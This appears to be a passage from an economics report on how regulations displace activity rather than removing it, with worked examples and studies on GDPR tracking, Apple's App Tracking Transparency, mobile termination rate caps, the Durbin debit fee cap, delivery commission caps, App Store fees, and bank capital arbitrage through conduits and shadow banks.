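The magazine's observations on its own site, such as which articles she reads, are *first-party data*. Her visit to the shop is *third-party data* for the magazine, because it comes from another company's service. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site she is visiting and lets that company recognize her on every site that uses its technology. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research in which ad prices fell by half without an identifier like this.

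### Why it helps to own the login

When the same woman opens Instagram, she is logged in, so Meta, which owns Instagram, can connect what she does on her phone with what she does on her laptop. Meta can also sell the ad space, choose the ad and measure much of the result without sending her data to anyone else.

A limit on tracking then costs Meta less, as a simple example shows. Suppose the magazine and a large platform each earn $2.00 per thousand views when they can use third-party data. Without it, the magazine earns $1.00, while the platform still has its own data and earns $1.80. A new rule requires permission for third-party tracking, and 30% of people give it. The magazine's average revenue per thousand views falls 35%, to $1.30, and the platform's falls 7%, to $1.86. If they sell the same number of views, the platform's share of their combined revenue rises from 50% to 59%, even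 though it earns less than before.

Consent rules can add to this advantage. Under the GDPR, a request for consent must list every company that will process the data, so the magazine has to ask on behalf of businesses its readers have never heard of. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that a website can share responsibility for a supplier's violations, which gives it a reason to prefer suppliers it trusts to comply.

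The advantage comes from having logged-in users more than from size. Deezer, a music streaming service far smaller than Google, told the Autorité de la concurrence that it had kept its ad prices up after Apple restricted tracking because its whole audience was logged in. Limits on tracking can also affect the largest platforms, because they collect data from other companies' sites too. Before the GDPR took effect, Johnson and colleagues found Google Analytics on 78% of the websites they studied and Facebook's tools on half.

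### Websites after the GDPR

Regulators could enforce the GDPR from May 25, 2018. Johnson and colleagues chose the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, about 27,000 in all after removing duplicates and sites that never loaded. Their software opened each homepage as if the visitor were in France and recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, the browser contacted. They ran it just before enforcement began and 13 more times by early December.

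Within a week, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. They defined a vendor's share as its fraction of all the links between websites and vendors. The index rose from 146 to 171, which is still low because the calculation treats many kinds of service as one market.

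| Change since just before the deadline | After one week | After 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | About 0 |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole rise in concentration. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6%. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent software, so consent requests seem to have had little effect on it. Website owners were choosing which suppliers to keep before their visitors could give or refuse consent.

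The figures for the first week are the most reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no group of websites unaffected by the GDPR, so they could only compare vendor use before and after it took effect. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year. If that growth continued, websites were still using slightly fewer vendors in December than they would have without the GDPR, even though the number had returned to 14.5.

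Peukert and colleagues followed more websites (over 110,000) and had data from a full year before the deadline. They too found that the use of outside vendors fell immediately and then resumed its upward trend. Third-party cookies, however, stayed below their earlier level until the data ended six months later. Every group of vendors lost business, but Google lost proportionally less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. According to Johnson and colleagues, these data show what an American visitor's browser would contact, so they capture the GDPR's effect only where websites also changed their behavior for people outside Europe. The two studies agree about Google despite this difference, which makes the short-run result fairly convincing.

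### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is an Apple policy rather than a law, but developers must follow it to reach iPhone users. Since April 26, 2021, apps have had to show a standard window asking users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If users agree, the app can read a code that identifies their device to advertisers. If they refuse, Apple withholds the code and forbids the developer to identify them by other means, but the developer may still use data about what they do inside the app.

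Companies that depended on the code told the French authority that they lost a lot of business. Criteo, which places targeted ads, handled 61% fewer ads in iPhone and iPad apps in August 2021 than in February, but 5% more in apps on Google's Android system. Adikteev, which helps apps win back lapsed users, reported that its sales fell 67% on Apple's system and rose 47% on Android. Both had an interest in reporting large losses, but a general slump in advertising is an unlikely explanation because their Android business grew. Admax, which sells ad space for app publishers, said that some spending had moved from Apple devices to Android but did not make up for what its customers lost, which puts the displacement ratio for those customers between 0 and 1.

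Meta was among the losers at first. In February 2022 its finance chief told investors that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Revenue fell from about $118 billion in 2021 to $117 billion in 2022, then rose to about $135 billion in 2023 and $165 billion in 2024. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 2022 fall Apple caused, because the economy was also weak and TikTok was taking users' time. But the recovery suggests that a company with billions of logged-in users can rebuild much of its targeting from its own data.

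The businesses that bought Meta's ads had fewer ways to adapt. The French authority cites a 2024 article by Guy Aridor and colleagues, which found that revenue fell by 39.4% at the companies that depended most on Meta to promote their products, largely because they gained fewer new customers. Companies lost less if they could switch to another platform, such as Google. Those that moved their budgets there would have sent more money to another of the largest advertising companies.

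Apple also sells ads, mainly in the App Store, and the Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's privacy changes had brought its advertising business a windfall, according to LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million* (2025). The *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) of AGCM, Italy's competition authority, reports that Apple's advertising division earned more and handled more ads after the change, and that Apple's App Store commissions also rose. This growth may not be due to ATT, because App Store advertising might have grown anyway. The evidence that Apple gained control over ad measurement is stronger. AppsFlyer, which used to tell developers independently which ads had worked, said that developers can now get this information about users who refuse tracking only through Apple, after Apple has processed it.

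### The French and Italian cases

On March 31, 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position. It found that the consent collected by Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) window is not valid under French and EU privacy law, so apps have to show a second window of their own. Users therefore have to agree to tracking twice but can refuse it once. The authority did not object to asking users about tracking. As Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains, Apple at first did not ask users of its own apps for consent, for which the French privacy regulator fined it, and later introduced only one window for its own ads. The privacy regulator also advised that small changes to the ATT window would let it satisfy the law without weakening users' protection.

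Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion that December and fined Apple €98.6 million (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro*, 2025). Both authorities thought the policy hurt small developers most because such developers have less data of their own, although the complaint in Italy came from Meta.

Apple argued in France that a little over half of users agree to tracking, that the advertising industry has adapted and is growing strongly, and that any harm comes from people's choices rather than the consent window. The French authority answered that most of the growth in Apple's figures came from giants such as Google, Amazon and TikTok, while small publishers were grouped under "Other". It added that an industry can adapt and still be worse off than it would have been without the window.

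The ruling gives too little weight to Apple's point about choice. Some people would refuse tracking even if they saw only a single, neutral window, so developers would lose that data under the authorities' preferred design too. The reported losses come from both these refusals and the extra ones that the second window causes, and nobody has separated the two. The cases are good evidence that Apple's design was unfair to its rivals, but they don't show how much of the rivals' losses the unfairness caused.

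Apple said it would appeal the Italian fine and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). Its French appeal was still undecided in April 2026, when a Paris court allowed the advertising associations behind the complaint to stay in the case, according to the online case tracker *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

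### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

Google nearly made a similar change on the web. In January 2020 it announced that Chrome, the world's most popular browser, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Rivals objected that they would lose their main way of recognizing people, while Google would still have data from its search engine, YouTube and logged-in accounts.

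The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in 2021, before the change took effect. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google promised not to favor its own advertising business when designing replacements for cookies, and not to remove cookies until the CMA's competition concerns were resolved. Google postponed the removal several times, then abandoned it in July 2024 and proposed asking users for their preference instead. It dropped the proposed prompt in April 2025, and the CMA released Google from its commitments that October.

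How far the CMA caused this outcome is unclear, since many publishers and advertisers also disliked the replacements, but the commitments gave it power over the timing. Google's rivals kept their access to the data, and Chrome users who don't change their settings can still be tracked by third-party cookies. In France, the advertising associations asked the competition authority for emergency measures against Apple before ATT launched. The authority refused in March 2021 and fined Apple four years later.

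### Did power move to the large platforms?

Google's reach also fell after the GDPR deadline, although the GDPR studies are often read as showing that tracking moved to Google. In the week after the deadline, the share of websites using Google Analytics dropped from 78% to 72%. The market shares and averages that Johnson and colleagues report imply that the average number of Google vendors per site fell from about 4.2 to 4.0 (5%), while the number belonging to neither Google nor Facebook fell from about 9.8 to 8.0 (19%). Like the platform in the magazine example, Google gained share because its rivals shrank faster.

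A larger share can still bring power, because a website with fewer suppliers to choose from may have to accept worse terms. Neither study observed prices, however. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal analysis suggesting that Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018.

How long this lasted is less certain. The 17% rise in concentration was measured after one week and had almost disappeared by December, when the data end. Only the 6% rise among advertising vendors remained. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, still cites the 17% figure as evidence that smaller companies are increasingly disadvantaged. Apple's policy had a more durable effect. Ogury, an advertising company, found the device code in 35% of ad requests in September 2021 and in only 10% the following June. The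 policy did not benefit large platforms as a group, however, since it cost Meta billions of dollars before Meta recovered.

Whether greater concentration is bad for privacy depends on what people fear. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) points out that when two tracking companies merge, concentration rises but fewer companies watch each person. That may help someone worried about a data leak from an obscure broker, but it may not help someone worried about concentrated influence, because a company present on more sites can build a fuller profile and use it to decide what millions of people see. Concentrated influence matters more for gradual disempowerment than data leaks do, so a count of trackers would make the GDPR look more successful than it was.

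### Was weak enforcement to blame?

Defenders of the GDPR reply that regulators barely enforced it against the companies that mattered most. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and in a later survey 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the money, staff or technology they needed. Most websites that asked for consent made it harder to refuse than to agree, and many loaded cookies before asking. In December 2020 France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, but under its national version of the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, rather than the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, predicts a long struggle in which companies such as Google and Facebook try to weaken the law's effects. Decarolis and Firullo argue in *Unlocking growth* that the GDPR's impact depends heavily on how it is governed, because national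 authorities interpret it differently and supervise with different intensity.

This reply explains the rebound well. Websites cut their vendors when they feared fines, and added them back when none came. But it doesn't explain the rise in concentration. That rise was greatest in the first week, when the fear of fines was probably strongest, and lasted longest in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. More fines for ordinary websites might therefore have increased Google's share. The way the GDPR sets fines may also have affected how many vendors sites cut. The maximum is 4% of a company's global revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks the same share of its revenue as one that depends on them. Sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with many.

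Stricter enforcement would be more likely to reduce concentration if it covered the data that large companies combine internally. Apple's definition of tracking covers only data from other companies' apps and websites, so a company that owns many services can combine more data without it counting as tracking. A 2020 CMA report used a wider definition, which also counts linking a person's activity across several sites or apps of the same company. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has similarly required the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from separate services, so Google has to ask before it uses what someone watches on YouTube to choose the ads beside her search results.

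## Price caps on one side of a platform

Rules that limit what a platform can charge often apply to only one of the groups it serves. In a *two-sided market*, a business connects two groups who each benefit from the other's presence. For example, a debit card is useful to shoppers only if shops accept it, and shops have little reason to accept it unless shoppers carry it. The business can make its money from either group, so it often charges one very little to attract the other. If a regulator caps the higher price, the business loses some of the money that let it keep the other price low.

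### How the waterbed effect works

Suppose it costs a mobile network €20 a month to serve a subscriber. The network also earns €10 a month from *termination rates*, the fees that other phone companies pay it to connect calls to her. She chose the network, but her callers cover these fees through their own phone bills and can't reach her number through any other network. The network can therefore keep the fees high even if it has many rivals.

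Those rivals do compete for subscribers, since each one brings in €10 from callers. If competition is strong enough to remove all profit, they will cut the subscription to €10, which together with the income from callers covers the €20 cost per subscriber. If a regulator then halves the income from calls to €5, the networks lose €5 on every subscriber until they raise the subscription to €15. This is a full waterbed effect. The network's income per subscriber is unchanged, so the displacement ratio, measured in money, is 1.

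A network with less competition would have charged more than €10 to begin with, and could absorb part of the cut. Genakos and Valletti work out how much in a model where each person picks one of several similar networks or goes without a mobile phone. Let *c* be the cost of serving a subscriber, *t* the income from calls to her, and *α* the share of the population that each network serves. Let *σ* measure how much people care about differences between networks other than price. Each network then charges

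*P* = *c* − *t* + *σ* / (1 − *α*)

The last term is the network's profit on each subscriber. When *t* falls by €1, the price tends to rise by €1. But a higher price makes some people give up their phones, so *α* falls and the profit on each subscriber shrinks a little. If *α*₀ is the share of people without a subscription, the price rises, for a small cut, by

(1 − *α*)² / [(1 − *α*)² + *α* × *α*₀]

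euros for every euro lost.

| Number of networks | People without a subscription | Share of the cut that subscribers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 82% |
| 4 | 20% | 94% |
| 2 or more | None | 100% |

Competition increases the share because competing networks have less profit to absorb the cut. The number of people without a phone matters because it is a sign that customers can leave the market altogether. If everyone is going to have a phone from some network, the networks lose nobody when they all raise prices together. The exception is a monopolist that already serves everyone, because it charges the most that its least willing customer will pay and would lose her if it raised the price.

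In the model, a regulator's cap on one price is most likely to raise another where competition is strong, which is also where the networks were making the least excess profit.

### Two studies of mobile phone bills

In a 2011 study, Genakos and Valletti tested the prediction with six years of data from more than twenty countries. They could compare bills in countries that had just capped termination rates with bills elsewhere, because regulators had introduced the caps at different times. To keep the comparison fair, they priced the same low, medium and heavy patterns of phone use in each country every quarter.

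Regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and raised mobile bills by about 5%. Estimates of the increase in bills ranged from 2% to 15%, and the central estimate is about €25 a year for each subscriber. Mobile prices were falling over these years, so many subscribers' bills would have fallen by less rather than risen.

How much of the loss from a 10% cut networks recover through a 5% rise depends on how much revenue each percentage applies to. If a network earns €10 from incoming calls and €10 from the subscription, a 10% cut to the first costs it €1 and a 5% rise in the second brings back €0.50. If the subscription is €30, the same rise brings back €1.50. Genakos and Valletti therefore looked at profits, which should stay the same if networks recover everything. Profits appeared to fall, so the networks probably did not recover everything. But the profit data were poor, and two of the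 three main estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

Vodafone, Europe's largest mobile operator, helped fund this research. When the European Commission proposed further cuts in 2008, the company cited a draft of the study and claimed that the cuts would leave the EU with almost 40 million fewer mobile users. It was using the prospect of displacement to argue against regulation, whether or not the earlier results still applied.

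In 2015 Genakos and Valletti, in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation*, extended the data to 27 countries and the years 2002 to 2011. Regulators kept tightening the caps over this period. In France, the limit for the two largest networks fell from almost 15 cents a minute in 2004 to 2 cents in 2011. Yet the average effect of regulation on bills over the whole decade was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is consistent with anything from a 3% rise in bills to a 1% fall for each 10% cut in termination rates.

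Their explanation is that people had started calling between mobile phones. Termination rates are only income for the mobile networks when calls come from landlines, but they are also a cost when the networks have to pay them to each other. High rates make it expensive for a network to win customers from a rival, because those customers will keep calling people who stayed with the rival. A cut can therefore make the networks compete harder and push bills down, which offsets the waterbed effect. In Britain, calls from landlines to mobiles and calls between different mobile networks were about equal in 2005, at roughly 16 billion minutes each. By 2012, calls from landlines to mobiles had fallen to 9.4 billion minutes, while calls between different mobile networks had risen to 43 billion.

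The pattern across countries fits this explanation. Where regulators introduced caps while mobile traffic was still relatively low, a 10% cut raised bills by about 3% over the decade. Where they introduced caps later, Genakos and Valletti found no waterbed effect. Countries that regulated late may have differed in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation, but it is much better evidence than the change in the average alone. Genakos and Valletti also found no measurable effect on profits, though the networks were cutting costs at the same time, which may have hidden losses from the caps.

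A displacement ratio can therefore change while the rule stays the same. Anyone who used the 2011 study to predict the effect of a cap that year would have been badly wrong, because its data ended in early 2006.

### Debit card fees in the United States

In a VoxEU column, Genakos and Valletti warned that capping one bank charge could raise others. A US cap on debit card fees soon made it possible to test this. When someone spends $40 with a debit card, the shop's bank pays an *interchange fee* to the bank that issued the card and generally passes the cost on to the shop. In 2009 the average fee was about 43 cents. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, required the Federal Reserve to keep the fee in proportion to the cost of processing a payment. Since October 2011, banks with more than $10 billion in assets have been limited to about 23 cents on a $40 purchase.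 Smaller banks are exempt, so researchers can compare the two groups.

The large banks had used some of this income to offer free checking accounts. Manuszak and Wozniak (2017), in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, estimate that without the cap, about 65% of these banks' checking accounts that paid no interest would have been free, compared with the 30% that were. Customers could still avoid a monthly fee by keeping enough money in the account, but the average minimum rose by more than $400, so people with small balances were the most likely to pay.

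Economists disagree about how much of the loss the banks recovered. *Competition and complementarities in retail banking* (Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, 2018) puts it at more than 90%. *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2019) estimates that the banks lost $5.5 billion a year and regained 42% of it through account fees. Mukharlyamov and Sarin think the first estimate is too high because large banks were attracting more deposits at the time, which would have increased their fee income anyway. An earlier version of their paper, *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers*, concluded that banks had fully offset their losses. The abstract of the published article, *Price regulation in two-sided markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2025), says only that they recovered "a significant portion".

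So the displacement ratio could be as low as 0.4 or close to 1. The lowest figure may be too low because exempt banks also responded to the cap. Manuszak and Wozniak found that small banks competing mainly with large ones cut free accounts by a little under half as much as the large banks did, because their rivals had become more expensive. Researchers who treat such banks as unaffected will underestimate the cap's effect on prices.

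Senator Richard Durbin wanted shops to pass their savings on to customers. To see whether they did, Mukharlyamov and Sarin studied gas stations, which sell a standard product and change prices often. The stations passed on at most 28%. The 2019 paper estimated these annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars:

| | From lower card fees | From higher account fees | From lower shop prices | Total |
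|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | −5.5 | +2.3 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Shops | +5.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +4.0 |
| Customers | 0 | −2.3 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The $1.5 billion estimate applies the upper bound on what gas stations passed on to all shops, so the total for customers is uncertain. The estimate of the shops' gain may also be too high. Banks cut debit card rewards, and the 2022 version of Mukharlyamov and Sarin's paper argues that the cap probably sped up the switch to credit cards, whose higher fees the cap does not cover. That switch would reduce or even eliminate the shops' savings and give banks a second way to recover their losses, which the 42% does not include.

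More recent research suggests that people who kept using debit cards from large banks lost the most. According to NBER's *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees?* (2026), a summary of work by Mark Egan and colleagues, they lost about $9.6 billion in rewards and free checking. Credit card users gained from lower shop prices and kept their rewards. This account depends on shops passing card fees on in their prices, which the gas station evidence gives some reason to doubt.

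Studies that begin when the cap took effect leave out what banks may have gained while the rule was being written. The first proposals would have capped credit card fees, but after heavy lobbying by card networks and financial firms, Congress chose to cap debit card fees instead. The Federal Reserve then proposed a limit of 12 cents per transaction, which it raised to 21 cents plus small additions after comments from industry and academics. On a $40 purchase, the 12-cent limit would have cut the fee by about 31 cents, compared with about 20 under the final rule. Banks would therefore have avoided about a third of the proposed cut even if they had never raised an account fee.

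The 21-cent cap may soon end. On October 26, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve had wrongly counted fixed costs, such as some software and labor, when it set the cap. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve’s 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (2026) notes that the court did not set a replacement, and that the Federal Reserve had already proposed, but not adopted, a cap of 14.4 cents. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Reserve’s Debit-Card Interchange Fee Cap* says the old cap applies until the court issues its formal mandate. The court would not normally do that before mid-December, because the parties have 45 days to ask for a rehearing. ConsumerAffairs' *Court strikes down debit-card swipe-fee cap, opening door to lower merchant costs* reports that banking groups have again warned that lower fees could make checking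 accounts more expensive. Past evidence suggests they are probably right, but the size of the increase is much harder to predict.

### Food delivery commissions

During the pandemic, restaurants that had lost their dine-in customers depended on delivery apps, some of which took as much as 30% of each order. San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, D.C. capped the commission at 15%, according to ITIF (2020), a think tank that opposed the caps. Jersey City set its cap at 10%. *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (2022) reports that the next day Uber Eats added a $3 fee for customers there and shortened its delivery range.

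On a $30 order, a fall in commission from 30% to 10% would cost the app $6. The new fee would recover $3 of that if the customer still ordered. The shorter delivery distance would also save the app money, though it doesn't appear in any price. It would cut some restaurants off from customers they used to reach, so a restaurant owner could pay a lower commission and still lose business.

This is one company's response in one city. *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2024) estimates a model of the wider market using data on orders, fees and the restaurants on each app. Caps raise the fees diners pay, so diners order less. But lower commissions also lead more restaurants to join and to cut their menu prices, so diners recover some of what they lose. In the simulations, restaurants still gained less from caps than everyone else lost, and diners did especially badly.

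*Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025) finds that the original commissions were still nearly twice the level that would be best for society, mainly because the apps ignore much of the benefit diners get from having more restaurants to choose from. The fees charged to diners were already close to the best level. Capping commissions therefore lowers a price that was too high, but it can also push diner fees above that level. A city could cap both, but then an app might have to reduce its service or leave.

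ITIF's main objection was that delivery apps already competed fiercely. In the mobile phone model, such competition would make a cap more likely to raise customers' fees, because the apps would have little profit to give up. If the apps have a good deal of market power, as Sullivan's later work suggests, they can absorb more of the cut.

### Apple's charges for going around the App Store

Apple's App Store connects iPhone owners with developers. For years Apple required developers to use its payment system and took a standard commission of 30% on digital purchases inside apps, or 15% from many smaller developers. Regulators and courts in Europe and the United States first made Apple allow other ways to pay, and in Europe other app stores, rather than capping the commission. Apple then charged developers for using these alternatives.

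The American case began in 2020, when Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers send customers elsewhere to pay. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged 27% on purchases made within a week after a customer followed a link. On a $10 purchase, Apple's usual share fell from $3.00 to $2.70, which is a displacement ratio of 0.9. Developers also had to pay another company to process the payment, so most gained nothing by using a link.

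Apple argued that developers should pay for its software tools, technology and access to iPhone owners, which they use wherever the payment takes place. This is a reasonable argument for some fee. But in April 2025 the judge found that Apple had chosen the 27% rate to protect its revenue and had afterwards sought a study to justify it. She held Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a complete ban went too far, and sent the case back for her to consider what Apple could fairly charge.

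In Europe, the Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow rival app stores and payment systems from March 2024. Developers who accepted Apple's new terms paid a lower commission but owed €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. The developer of an app with 3 million such installations would owe €1 million a year, even if the app came from a rival store. Apple argued, as it had in the United States, that developers were paying for its technology. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for continuing to restrict how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed, and that June it announced another set of fees, including a 5% commission meant to replace the charge per installation.

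Apple could lose most of its commission and still have power over developers, because it reviews apps sold through the App Store and, in Europe, also checks apps from rival stores before they can run on an iPhone. It could also lose power while its fees kept its revenue unchanged, if a successful rival store gave developers an alternative. The research on phones, debit cards and food delivery tracks prices and profits, so it can show that a bank recovered 42% of its lost income but not whether the bank gained or lost influence over the next rule.

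## Bank capital rules and lending outside banks

Unlike a cap on debit card fees, which limits what a bank can earn, a capital requirement raises the bank's cost of making a loan. A lender that doesn't face the same requirement may be able to lend more cheaply, which gives borrowers a reason to use it instead. This is regulatory arbitrage, because the loan is much the same and the main difference is the lender's legal status.

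### The cost of holding equity

Suppose a bank lends a company $100. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rules required about $8 of that money to be *equity*, also called capital, which comes from the bank's shareholders. The bank could borrow the other $92 from depositors and other lenders. If the company repays only $95, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing. With only $2 of equity, the same loss would leave the bank $3 short of what it owes, and the government might have to pay.

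Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors because they take the first losses. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, put the difference at 5 percentage points a year, so the equity adds

$8 × 5% = $0.40

a year to the cost of the loan. A lender that needed only $2 of equity would pay an extra $0.10. It could charge the company $0.30 less than the bank does and still give its shareholders the same return.

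Being outside the rules doesn't guarantee this saving. No government insures a nonbank's lenders, so they may themselves require it to hold a lot of equity. Before 2008, banks avoided this problem by putting loans into separate companies and guaranteeing those companies' debts.

### Commercial-paper conduits before 2008

These companies, called conduits, bought mortgages, business loans and other assets that typically came due in three to five years. They paid for these assets by selling *commercial paper*, short-term debt that they usually had to repay within 30 days. Every few weeks they sold new paper to repay the old. Paying for loans by selling securities to investors is a form of securitization, and it normally passes the risk of loss to those investors. Regulators therefore let banks hold less capital against securitized loans.

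Banks that used conduits kept most of the risk, because they promised to repay the investors. A bank that gave a credit guarantee had to pay whatever happened to the assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned them. If it gave a liquidity guarantee instead, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators regarded this as help with a temporary shortage of cash. American banks at first needed no capital for it, and from 2004 they needed a tenth of the normal amount.

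But the banks wrote the contracts so that default would come late, for example only after a rating agency had downgraded the assets below investment grade. Most paper came due within weeks, so investors who heard bad news could collect their money before default. Investors therefore had almost the same protection as under a credit guarantee, while the bank needed far less capital.

| Per $100 of assets, each year | Full capital requirement | Liquidity guarantee from 2004 |
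|---|---|---|
| Equity the bank needs | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Extra cost of that equity | $0.40 | $0.04 |
| Income from the conduit | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gain or loss | −$0.30 | +$0.06 |

The income figure is approximate because Acharya and colleagues took it from the accounts of only two banks. Income would have to be four times higher for conduits to break even under the full capital requirement.

The timing also suggests that capital rules drove the growth of conduits. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts in similar vehicles. American accounting authorities then began to consider making banks put conduits on their balance sheets, and the conduit market stopped growing. In July 2004, bank regulators confirmed that conduit assets would not count towards the main capital requirement, regardless of the accounting rules. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then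 grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. There was no such increase in paper from mortgage companies and other sponsors with looser capital rules.

American banks also had to meet a simpler requirement, a minimum ratio of equity to total assets. They could leave a conduit out of this calculation if they sold notes whose buyers took on its "expected" losses. Expected losses were tiny, so the notes covered only about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of its $93 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

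Spain and Portugal are the best comparison. They required the same capital whether a bank held assets itself or in a conduit, and their banks set up no conduits. In other countries, banks with less equity relative to their total assets used more liquidity guarantees, but they did not use more credit guarantees, which saved no capital. That difference would be hard to explain if the banks had mainly wanted the assets.

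On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped buying new paper from many conduits. The market for this paper shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and the banks had to honor their guarantees. Conduits repaid 97.5% of the paper in full, and investors whose paper had a credit or liquidity guarantee lost nothing.

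Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors of conduits lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, of which commercial banks lost $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion. Outside investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. The totals are uncertain because they depend on assumed losses of 5% or 15% of the assets' value. The division between sponsors and investors is more reliable because it is based on records of which conduits defaulted.

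Some banks' guarantees were very large relative to their capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $68.6 billion in conduits and $31.2 billion of capital, so a 15% loss on the conduits would have cost it a third of its capital.

Measured by the risk to banks, the displacement ratio for assets in conduits was therefore close to 1, and may have been above it. Without a capital requirement, a bank could have kept the same assets and paid for them partly with insured deposits, whose owners have little reason to withdraw in a panic, whereas the conduits depended on investors who could leave within a month. But the conduits held only part of the banks' assets. Citigroup's were about a twentieth the size of its balance sheet, so the requirement still applied to most of its assets.

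### Mortgages after 2010

After the crisis, regulators raised capital requirements, and more lending moved to *shadow banks*, which make loans but don't take deposits. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, found that shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. This shift could happen without the planning that banks had put into the conduits, because a family whose bank had become slower or stricter could apply somewhere else.

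To find out how much regulation had to do with it, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that affected some parts of the country more than others:

- higher capital requirements
- new rules on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a company to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over earlier mortgages
- the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed

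In each case, banks cut back in the markets where the burden on them had grown most. Shadow banks "partially filled these gaps", according to Buchak and colleagues, so the displacement ratio for the loans themselves is between 0 and 1.

They also built a model of the mortgage market, in which regulation explains about 60% of the growth in shadow banks and technology about 30%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, although an earlier draft reached a similar split (up to 55% for regulation and 35% for technology). Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, which suggests that many of their customers were paying for better service. Some of those customers would probably have left the banks even if the rules had not changed.

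Most of the risk on these mortgages may not have moved to the new lenders. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* notes that online lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and guarantee investors against default. Banks also sell mortgages to them, so when a borrower switches from a bank to an online lender, the same two companies may still bear the risk of default.

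### Corporate loans and guidance on leveraged lending

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several lenders share. American regulators keep a register of who holds each share. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compare different lenders' holdings of the same loan at the same time, so trouble at the borrower cannot explain why a bank with little capital sold its share while a stronger bank kept one. The paper also uses unexpected parts of the American version of Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks would not have adjusted to them in advance. Banks with less capital kept less of their loans, especially loans with high capital requirements, and nonbanks took over the shares they gave up.

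During the 2008 crisis, loans held by nonbanks with fragile funding were less likely to be renewed and had more volatile prices. A company that borrows easily from such lenders in good years might therefore struggle to replace the loan in bad ones. This evidence predates Basel III, so the nonbanks involved may have been funded differently from those that took over loans later.

Regulators can also push loans out of banks without changing the capital requirement. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance to discourage banks from risky *leveraged lending*, meaning loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance had an effect only after regulators clarified it in 2014. The large banks under the closest supervision then cut back, and leveraged lending moved to nonbanks. Kim and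 colleagues found no sign that the nonbanks had laxer standards, but they did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the loans they were taking over.

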